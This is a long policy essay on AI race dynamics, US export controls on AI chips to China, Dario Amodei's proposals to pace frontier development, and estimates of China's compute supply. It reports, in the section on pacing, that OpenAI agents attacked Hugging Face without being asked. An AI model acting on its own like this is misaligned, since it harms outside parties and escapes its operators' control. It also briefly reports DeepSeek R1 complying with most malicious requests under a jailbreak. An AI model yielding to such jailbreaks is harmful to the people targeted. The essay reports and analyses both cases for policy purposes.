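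The number of teams also matters, because the top two tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the average risk with n teams is 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

In this model the second team stays safe once it can't win at an acceptable risk. Other models differ on how followers behave. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that choose whether to race or to pause, where racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When they are nearly level, both tend to race. When the gap is wide, the leader may pause while the follower races on in the hope of overtaking it, and an accident in the follower's laboratory would harm both countries. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), by contrast, weak followers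 don't use a risky technology unless they catch up with the leader. Supporters of chip controls want China to be that kind of follower. The leader would then have to end any pause before China caught up.

### What rivals know about each other

A lead can reassure a developer only if the developer knows it has one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that revealing rivals' capabilities can reduce or increase the danger, because countries compete less if they learn they are far apart and harder if they learn they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. AI may be such a race if the first powerful system can speed up the development of the next.

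In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is generally higher when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 50 per cent if the teams know no one's capabilities, not even their own, and 67 per cent if they know everyone's.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the best model is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the only stable outcome (among strategies that depend only on the current position) is a race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and at high risk only pacing is. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities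 for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

The two models give different results for the effect of information about rivals because they treat timing differently. Teams in the older model choose their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, and each can slow down if the other does too. This seems more realistic, since AI companies release new systems every few months and react to what their rivals do.

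It also suggests that two firms that are exactly level can both hold back if the danger is great enough. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and then pauses until either safety research or the rival catches up.

### Amodei's case for pacing at home and controls abroad

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the best-known proposal to combine a slowdown with chip controls. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", and that he worried about an equally matched United States and China.

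In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The essay proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

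Amodei also insisted in the essay that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he therefore wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. The controls are his answer to the most common objection to any American slowdown, which is that China would carry on.

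In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He still rejects a pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Instead, he outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both recursive self-improvement and the general pace of progress.

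He also asks Congress for three bills on chips, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI and wrote a long reply to the essay. The AI OVERWATCH Act covers chip sales. According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, the Chip Security Act would require mechanisms for detecting smuggling, and the MATCH Act would make it harder for China to get chipmaking equipment from suppliers in other countries.

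Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). It also waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve the next one. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

### Spending the lead

The simplest way to use a lead is for the leader to slow down unilaterally and work on safety. If the follower continues at the same speed, a nine-month lead allows at most nine months of delay before the follower catches up. The leader could use those nine months by stopping completely for nine months or by working at half speed for eighteen.

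The American lead is too short by Amodei's own figures. In the September essay, he hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But in November he wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as the news site Freedom Bunker reports in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even if the United States used up its whole lead, it would gain a year at best, and China would have caught up by the most dangerous point.

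The United States could slow down more without losing its lead if the controls also slowed China's progress. Suppose they held China to 80 per cent of American developers' full speed. The Americans could then slow to 80 per cent as well and keep their whole lead, and after five years they would have gained a year for safety work. China would also have less to copy from a slower leader, since its developers learn from American models and methods. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when judged by whether China would push the frontier forward by itself. If he is right, an American slowdown would reduce the lead by less than the simple calculation implies.

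Many safety measures use up very little of the lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the rules that American lawmakers were debating in 2025, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These rules mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities and report what they find. Alexander estimated that the tests would cost about $25 million, a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 per cent, and he allowed another 1 per cent for later rules such as outside audits.

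On these figures, a tenfold advantage in compute would become an advantage of about 9.8. By the earlier lag formula (ln R / ln G), this shortens the lead by about three days if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and by about a week if it grows threefold. Selling China advanced chips would shorten the lead much more. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress in which such sales reduce the American advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold, a loss of about seven months at the faster growth rate. Some safety rules may also protect the lead. SB 53, for example, makes developers report how they secure unreleased model weights, and good security makes those weights harder for Chinese spies to steal.

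Alexander's estimate is a good answer to people who oppose modest safety rules because of China, but it doesn't show that a real slowdown would use up little of America's lead. If all American developers waited six weeks, they would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead that Amodei describes. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each new model could use up more, though researchers could still use older models in their work during the wait.

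### Trading the lead

The leader could also use its lead to bargain with the follower. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement because each side does better by keeping it. But when the rewards of coming first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Presumably a follower close behind would rather try to win, and a leader very far ahead has little reason to share.

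A larger lead never makes it harder for the leading country to slow down on its own. But a lead can become too large for a deal with a rival, so export controls that keep widening the gap might eventually make a deal less likely. A leader that has already used its lead to slow down and work on safety also has less to offer a rival.

An agreement would also depend on what the United States offered. If China broke the agreement, the United States could cut off rented computing power but couldn't take back delivered chips. Chinese developers already badly want overseas compute, so rented access may be the most useful thing the United States has to trade. Amodei's third step doesn't go this far, since he wants to coordinate with China while keeping the controls in place.

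### Would the leader slow down?

A leader might use its lead to go faster, for example by putting more chips into research instead of safety work. This can't happen in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which assumes that a team sure to win gains nothing from finishing early, but real companies earn money from better AI models even when no rival is close behind.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this incentive. In its model, firms advance a technology until they decide to stop for good, and more advanced technology brings both higher profits and a greater risk of a disaster that ends all profits. Even a firm whose rival never got started continues until the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the added risk. Competition usually pushes the technology past that point, but in several of the paper's examples it goes only slightly further if firms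 can see immediately when a rival stops. In those examples, even an enormous lead would change little. A lead could matter much more under secrecy, because firms that learn too late that a rival has stopped may both continue until disaster strikes.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some experimental evidence. The experiment paired up 338 participants, who chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice gave a larger immediate reward but increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, which fits the indirect pathway.

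However, the effect of being ahead depended on what the players had just done. It made them more careful if both had just played safe, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 in the other). For players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimated effect disappeared or reversed. A developer that gained its lead by taking risks might therefore keep taking them. The opponent's behaviour had the clearest influence. An unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80 per cent. The findings about race position are exploratory, and the results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. The players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI disaster would harm everyone, so this is weak evidence about companies and governments.

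A lead alone doesn't seem to make developers slow down. American companies were already ahead of Chinese ones when, by Amodei's account, progress accelerated in the summer of 2026. He called for pacing only after that acceleration and the attack on Hugging Face. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's first model, in which firms hold back when the danger is high enough. On this view, evidence of danger gives developers the reason to slow down, and a lead over China makes it easier to do so.

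Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company will sometimes give up time, but there is a limit to how long it will wait alone. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, although Amodei thinks the right period is at least four times as long.

### The nearest rivals are American

Most of the pressure on an American laboratory comes from other American laboratories. Alberto Romero argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, while Anthropic has paused general release of its own. Amodei writes in the November essay that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

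In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the gap between the first and second teams affects the leader's safety. If both teams are American, pushing a third-place Chinese team further behind does not make the leader any safer.

This conclusion depends on all teams feeling the same enmity towards each other. If enmity varies, the leader's safety is limited by the smallest Δ/e among its rivals, which may belong to the rival furthest behind. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9. The American rival would allow a safety level of 0.5, but the Chinese one allows only 0.33. If export controls doubled the Chinese gap to 0.6, the leader's safety could rise to 0.5. The American rival would then set the limit, so further controls on China would have no effect.

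So a lot depends on how much American companies mind losing to each other. Their leaders speak as if they would welcome a joint slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The companies also have a great deal to lose commercially. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current positions would benefit Anthropic, which is a reason not to let the companies set the terms.

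The best reply is that Congress can slow all American developers at once. A legal waiting period would apply equally to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so none of them would lose ground to the others by observing it. They might still lose ground to Chinese developers, which Congress cannot bind by the same rule, but a lead protected by chip controls would reduce that worry. The indirect pathway is convincing as a way to make it less risky for the US to regulate its own developers, but much weaker as a prediction that companies will slow down on their own once China falls further behind.

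### A government that wants to keep the lead

Domestic rules require a government willing to pass them. President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Romero, while Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". A government that holds Trump's view has strong reason to build a lead but little reason to use it to slow down. In the race model, such a government also has a high e, so a lead of any given size produces less safety.

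Supporters of the controls can reply that governments change their minds, particularly after accidents, and that a later government can only use a lead to slow down if an earlier one has built it. The current administration has also taken small steps in this direction. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with leading AI companies, calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and that the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Both measures could make a later slowdown easier to verify, though neither slows development itself.

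A lead held in reserve is less useful if development at home also speeds up, because American developers could then reach dangerous capabilities before any government decided to use the lead to slow down. Congress also seems likely to act on chips before it acts on the pace of AI development. According to Rocco, the three chip bills are due to go into an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, while Amodei calls his proposal for pacing legislation "an early outline".

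## Why do people who disagree about the pace of AI support the same controls?

Export controls on AI chips impose no requirements on American AI developers, so people who want those developers to slow down and people who want them to speed up can both support the policy. Safety advocates hope the controls will delay powerful AI in China and let American developers be cautious without falling behind. National security officials want to keep the chips away from China's armed forces and police. People who want American AI to advance as fast as possible (often called accelerationists) want to hold back the main rival and keep scarce chips for American companies. But some well-known supporters of fast progress would rather sell China the chips, and some safety advocates distrust the idea of an American lead.

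### What each group wants from the controls

Among safety advocates, Dario Amodei wants the controls to hold China back while democracies pace their own development. Scott Alexander argues more narrowly that ordinary safety rules would shorten America's lead by days, while chip sales would shorten it by months. Both value the lead partly because it gives time for caution.

National security officials support the controls because of AI's military uses, the reason the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given since 2022. Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, set out their central premise in Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Under China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, commercial AI also goes to the armed forces and intelligence services, so chips sold to a Chinese company may also help the army. The security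 camp therefore has reason to care about the total number of chips China gets, including those that only run existing models, while many safety advocates worry more about the chips that train the next frontier model.

This concern has support in both parties. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records both the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accusing Nvidia's business of endangering national security. Two of the chip bills before Congress, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, also have bipartisan support, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026).

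Other supporters talk mainly about winning the AI race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that any leakage of chips hurts American companies and gives China an advantage in it, as Horsley reported in *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accused Nvidia of a disregard for security that "endangered America's lead in the AI race", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The GAIN AI Act reflected another part of this view, that scarce chips should go to American companies.

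These groups can support the same controls if they agree that chips matter and that an American lead is better than parity or a Chinese lead, even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is or how fast it should advance. According to Chhabra's testimony, China lags meaningfully only in compute, so people who want to slow Chinese AI settle on chips, whatever their motive. China added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity generation in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and it has more science graduates and a much larger manufacturing base.

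Even opponents of AI regulation tend to accept that hardware is the easiest thing to control. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an article in From the New World, a newsletter that generally opposes AI regulation, makes this point about domestic policy. It calls a neutral limit on hardware, such as a cap on compute, the best theoretical compromise with effective altruists, whose movement includes many AI safety advocates. It also prefers measurable limits to licences, because licensing lets officials favour established companies. Export controls are a licensing system, so they fit this preference badly. But American AI developers don't need the licences to buy chips at home, so they can accept export controls much more easily than a cap on their own compute.

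### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, combines the safety and competition arguments. Anthropic expects that by 2028 there will be AI that transforms the economy and the balance of power, and the paper describes two scenarios for that year.

In the first scenario, the United States has tightened the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, disrupted Chinese distillation of American models and sped up AI adoption. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a breakthrough model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, and Washington has more leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

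In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models trail American models by only a few months. China puts its slightly weaker models to use faster, in its economy and its armed forces. Its cyber forces get into more American infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

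Anthropic's safety argument partly applies the indirect pathway to governments as well as companies. It also argues that Chinese developers take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. This supports delaying Chinese AI in particular, though it does little to show whether American precautions are good enough.

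A lead of 12 to 24 months looks optimistic given the compute figures. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the earlier lag formula (ln R / ln G), an elevenfold gap amounts to a lead of about 26 months if effective compute grows threefold a year, but under 11 months if it grows fifteenfold. Anthropic expects AI progress to accelerate, which would shorten the lead, and the compute gap to widen, which would lengthen it. A two-year lead would require both a widening gap and much less copying of American models.

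Anthropic is also vague about what the United States should do with the lead. It recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and exports of American AI, but no limit on the pace of American development. Amodei proposed such limits four months later, which would shrink the lead or at least slow its growth. Anthropic describes the competition as having no finish line, so it is unclear when the leader could safely relax. Neither scenario includes a disaster caused by a leading American model, the outcome that worries many safety advocates most.

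Anthropic has a commercial interest in these recommendations that its paper doesn't discuss. It competes with Chinese developers, loses sales when they copy its models cheaply, and faces fewer rival bidders for chips under export controls. Promoting American AI abroad would also help it find customers. But Anthropic has given up some business for its position. According to Chhabra, it has refused since September 2025 to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms based in China. Its commercial interest is a good reason to check its factual claims against independent evidence, but not to dismiss them.

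### Accelerationists who would sell the chips

Accelerationists are split on the controls. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, both want rapid progress and have favoured sales to China.

Huang stepped down in November 2026, and the chair of Nvidia's board then said the board did not intend to bring him back. Within days, on 23 November, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him (Nolan, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nvidia confirms that he is again its president, chief executive and a board member.

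Huang has warned that keeping Nvidia out of China strengthens Chinese chipmakers. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, he said that compliance with export rules was essential to national security, according to KIOS. That commits Nvidia to obeying the controls, but it doesn't show that Huang thinks they are wise. Sacks argued more broadly in 2025 that the country that spreads its technology fastest and builds the largest network of partners would win. He criticised the AI Diffusion Rule as almost 200 pages of regulation that kept even close allies from adopting American technology.

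Believing that chips matter and that America should lead is not quite enough to justify export controls, since Huang and Sacks can accept both. Supporters also need to believe that withholding chips protects America's lead. Whether it does depends partly on what the race is about. Selling chips helps a rival if the goal is to have the most capable AI. But if the goal is for the world to run on American hardware and software, refusing to sell chips means losing customers. Huang's company benefits from the second view about as clearly as Anthropic benefits from the first.

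The same disagreement exists within the Trump administration. Horsley describes a tug-of-war between the Commerce Department, which largely promotes sales abroad, and departments such as the Treasury that want a tougher line on China. When a reporter asked, in effect, about these two approaches, Trump said he "can't say either is wrong or right". He opposes slowing American AI, but this hasn't settled his view of the controls. He allowed H200 sales in December 2025, and his administration restricted remote access eleven months later.

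Bessent's support for controls also has limits. In the week of the remote access rule, he said sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the transfer of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that the two chipmakers had asked to sell. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has identified as having links to the Chinese military. These figures count approvals, not completed sales, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. But they show how much two supporters of export controls can disagree. Six days before Trump announced the sales, Chhabra had urged the Senate to keep H200-class chips from China.

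### Safety advocates who doubt the controls

Some safety advocates care more about delaying powerful AI than about who builds it first. They think that if nobody knows how to control such a system, an American one is as dangerous as a Chinese one, so they would give up some of America's lead for more time everywhere. They may still support the controls, because the controls set China back without directly advancing American research. But chips are scarce, so American companies will probably buy many of the chips that China can't.

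This side effect looks small compared with the delay in China. Suppose American developers have 10 units of compute, Chinese developers have 1, and chipmakers have 1 more to sell. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, selling that unit in America instead of China brings the American frontier forward by ln(11/10) / ln 15 ≈ 0.035 years, or about 13 days. It sets Chinese developers back by ln 2 / ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years, or about three months. Someone who cares only about the date of the first dangerous system should count those 13 days against the policy, because that date depends on the American frontier.

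Other safety advocates think the controls make a joint pause with China harder, because Beijing sees them as an attempt to dominate it. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks engagement with China works best when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities.

Much of this disagreement depends on how bad Chinese success would be. Armstrong and colleagues' measure of enmity, e, helps to make this clear. Let s be the probability that the first powerful AI works as intended, and c the probability that China builds it. Count safe American AI as 1, safe Chinese AI as 1 − e and a disaster as 0. If s is the same for both countries, the expected value is

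s × (1 − c × e)

Suppose that racing gives s = 0.7 and c = 0.1, while slowing down at home gives s = 0.9 and c = 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they show how people who are equally worried about AI can reach opposite conclusions:

| Assumption | Value of racing | Value of slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese success is nearly as bad as disaster (e = 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Chinese success is nearly as good as American success (e = 0.2) | 0.69 | 0.83 |
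| e = 0.8, and controls halve China's chances in both cases | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The first two rows differ only in e. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory prefers to race, even with a 30 per cent risk of disaster, while someone who expects China to use safe AI tolerably well prefers to slow down. With export controls, in the third row, the first person also prefers to slow down, as Amodei hopes. But if the controls also damaged cooperation with China, so that s under a slowdown fell from 0.9 to 0.8, slowing down would be worth no more than racing.

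### Where the coalition divides

The groups disagree most about what the United States should do with a lead once it has one, and about whether it should also restrain itself.

| Group | Aim | Preferred policy | Point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates who back controls (Amodei, Alexander) | Later AI in China, more caution at home | Chip controls with safety rules or pacing at home | Want to spend some of the lead on safety |
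| Safety advocates who doubt controls | Later AI everywhere | A slowdown or joint pause | Would give up some of the lead |
| National security supporters (Scott, Moolenaar) | Deny China military and surveillance uses | Strict controls and enforcement | Want to keep the lead for as long as China is a rival |
| Accelerationists who back controls | Fast American progress, a slower rival | Chip controls, few limits at home | Want to extend the lead |
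| Accelerationists who favour sales (Huang, Sacks) | A world that relies on American technology | Wide exports | Think market share protects the lead |

Controls on China let the first, third and fourth groups put off these questions, while a law to slow American developers would force them to choose. That helps explain why the chip bills have made progress in Congress while Amodei's pacing law remains an outline. A bill that combined the two might win over safety advocates but lose the votes of members who support chip controls to win a race.

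The groups would also use a lead differently. Chhabra thinks the armed forces and intelligence agencies should get the best models from every leading American developer, because a lead in frontier models is of little use if China adopts AI faster. That suits the security camp and most accelerationists. Safety advocates who want more testing before anyone relies on a new model have reason to hesitate, particularly about military uses.

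Remote access could also divide people who support the same controls. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, calls the November rule good but imperfect. According to the discussion, the rule leaves a gap for American data centres, which could lead Chinese companies to rent chips in northern Virginia instead of Malaysia. That move achieves nothing for someone who wants to deny China compute, but it could be an improvement for someone who wants something to bargain with, because Washington can cut off a data centre in Virginia much more easily than one in Malaysia.

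Supporters of the controls would probably also want different terms for lifting them. A safety advocate might trade them for a slowdown that both countries could verify. The security camp would still object, mainly because China could use its new chips for surveillance and weapons. An accelerationist would object both to selling chips to a rival and to accepting limits at home.

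## How much computing power have the controls kept from China?

In 2026 Chinese companies had access to AI chips equivalent to 3 to 6 million H100s, and the United States had at least six times as much. The controls have probably kept a few million more from them. But close to half of China's supply comes from smuggling or from renting American chips abroad, so the size of the gap depends heavily on enforcement. All these figures are estimates, because smugglers don't report their sales and the four big American cloud companies wouldn't tell the newsletter ChinaTalk what share of their chips serves Chinese customers.

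### China's chips by source

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. Nvidia's H20 counts as about 0.15 (2,368 / 15,832). Like TPP, the unit ignores memory, and the H20 may be better than an H100 at running trained models. H100-equivalents are therefore a better guide to China's ability to train models than to its ability to serve users.

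The fullest public breakdown is Aqib Zakaria's from April 2026, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales estimates, mostly from Epoch AI |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and Epoch AI data |
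| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation based on known data centres |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, independently reached almost the same total by estimating how much compute Chinese companies need to train and serve their models. His method involved even more guesswork. Zakaria is confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude.

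Chips that China bought before the first rule in October 2022 now make up only 2 per cent of the total, or about 63,000 H100-equivalents. The A800 and H800, which that rule still allowed, added about 155,000 in one year, and the H20 added another 224,000 by April 2025. About 86 per cent of the compute China bought legally therefore arrived after the controls began. In their first year, the controls changed which Nvidia chips China bought more than they reduced its supply.

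Huawei made more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute in this count, though it is unclear how well its chips perform in practice. Domestic chips account for a third of China's supply only because that supply is small. Using deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's output at 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026, measured by computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the 2026 figure at just under 4 per cent.

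Estimates from later in 2026 are higher. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. In a new model that ChinaTalk published in November, rented chips number roughly 1.2 million and make up a fifth of the total, which implies a total of about 6 million. The increase since April comes from both real growth and changes in method, but it is hard to say how much comes from each.

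### Licences granted and chips delivered

Licensed sales of the H200 and similar chips had added very little to these totals by late 2026, even though the US had approved many more. Licence data for December 2025 to May 2026, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November, show 879,868 chips approved out of 3.4 million requested. Tencent was approved for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had approval for about 150,000, half from Nvidia and half from AMD.

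Few of these chips seem to have reached their buyers. By May about ten companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. The committee's documents list the orders for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as approved but "not shipped". According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and has since stopped these shipments.

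Beijing has also in effect blocked imports of the H200 to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, according to *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. The article also mentions a large stock of H200s said to be in Hong Kong, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account unless the chips arrived after July or came without a licence.

If every approved chip had arrived, China would have gained at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice its earlier legal purchases combined. But the American controls don't explain most of the shortfall in deliveries, because BIS had approved the sales.

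The 2.5 million chips that BIS did not approve are better evidence of what the controls withhold. They equal more than half of IFP's estimate of China's entire supply. The figure may overstate the controls' effect, because buyers who expect BIS to cut their orders may ask for more than they need, and Beijing might have blocked these chips too. But the applications covered only H200-class chips, and Chinese companies would presumably have ordered Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips if they could. This evidence supports only a rough estimate of a few million chips.

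*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calculates that sales up to the new licensing policy's volume cap would raise China's processing power by over 250 per cent relative to its projected 2026 baseline. The baseline is presumably the compute that China would otherwise add in the year, since 250 per cent of its existing stock would be at least 7 million chips. Just 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2, the largest data centre of the American company xAI, had in March 2026.

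### Chips rented abroad

Estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad are closer than they first appear. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports IFP's estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk estimated the share at two-fifths in mid-November, then at one-fifth about a week later, using a new model. In absolute terms, though, IFP's figure for 2026 is about 1 million H100-equivalents and ChinaTalk's is about 1.2 million. The shares differ mainly because the estimates of China's total supply differ.

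Epoch AI tracks overseas data centres with links to Chinese tenants, and about 94 per cent of their compute is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch's data that sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If rentals grew that fast and stood at 1.2 million in November, ChinaTalk's April estimate of 1 million was probably too high at the time.

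It now looks as though Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, despite that April article's doubts about delays in sending data over long distances. A developer can run the whole job inside the foreign data centre, where the chips are newer and sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, which could only have rented or smuggled them. His analysis is informal, but it fits ChinaTalk's estimate that rented chips make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models.

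BIS had already prevented some growth before it issued the remote access rule in November. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without a decision. Those chips would have roughly doubled the rented pool. Oracle also cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

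The rule has had little time to affect the totals, since existing providers are still in their grace period. ChinaTalk estimates that for every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule stops, China's frontier compute will be a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. If the relationship is linear, stopping half of the rented compute would delay China by five or six months, and stopping all of it would delay China by nearly a year.

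The rule's effect will depend partly on its exemption for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Such a company can plausibly say that it uses many of its chips to recommend videos, and BIS would have to find out how many.

### Smuggled chips

Later estimates of chip smuggling build on a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by a plausible volume for each. Its evidence includes individual orders worth more than $100 million and the arrest of three people in Singapore over servers worth $390 million.

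ChinaTalk's cumulative figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents includes an estimate for 2025. Such estimates are fragile. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after a single criminal case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware.

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the bottom of that range exceeds the compute in all the H20s that China bought legally. Epoch AI combined two methods:

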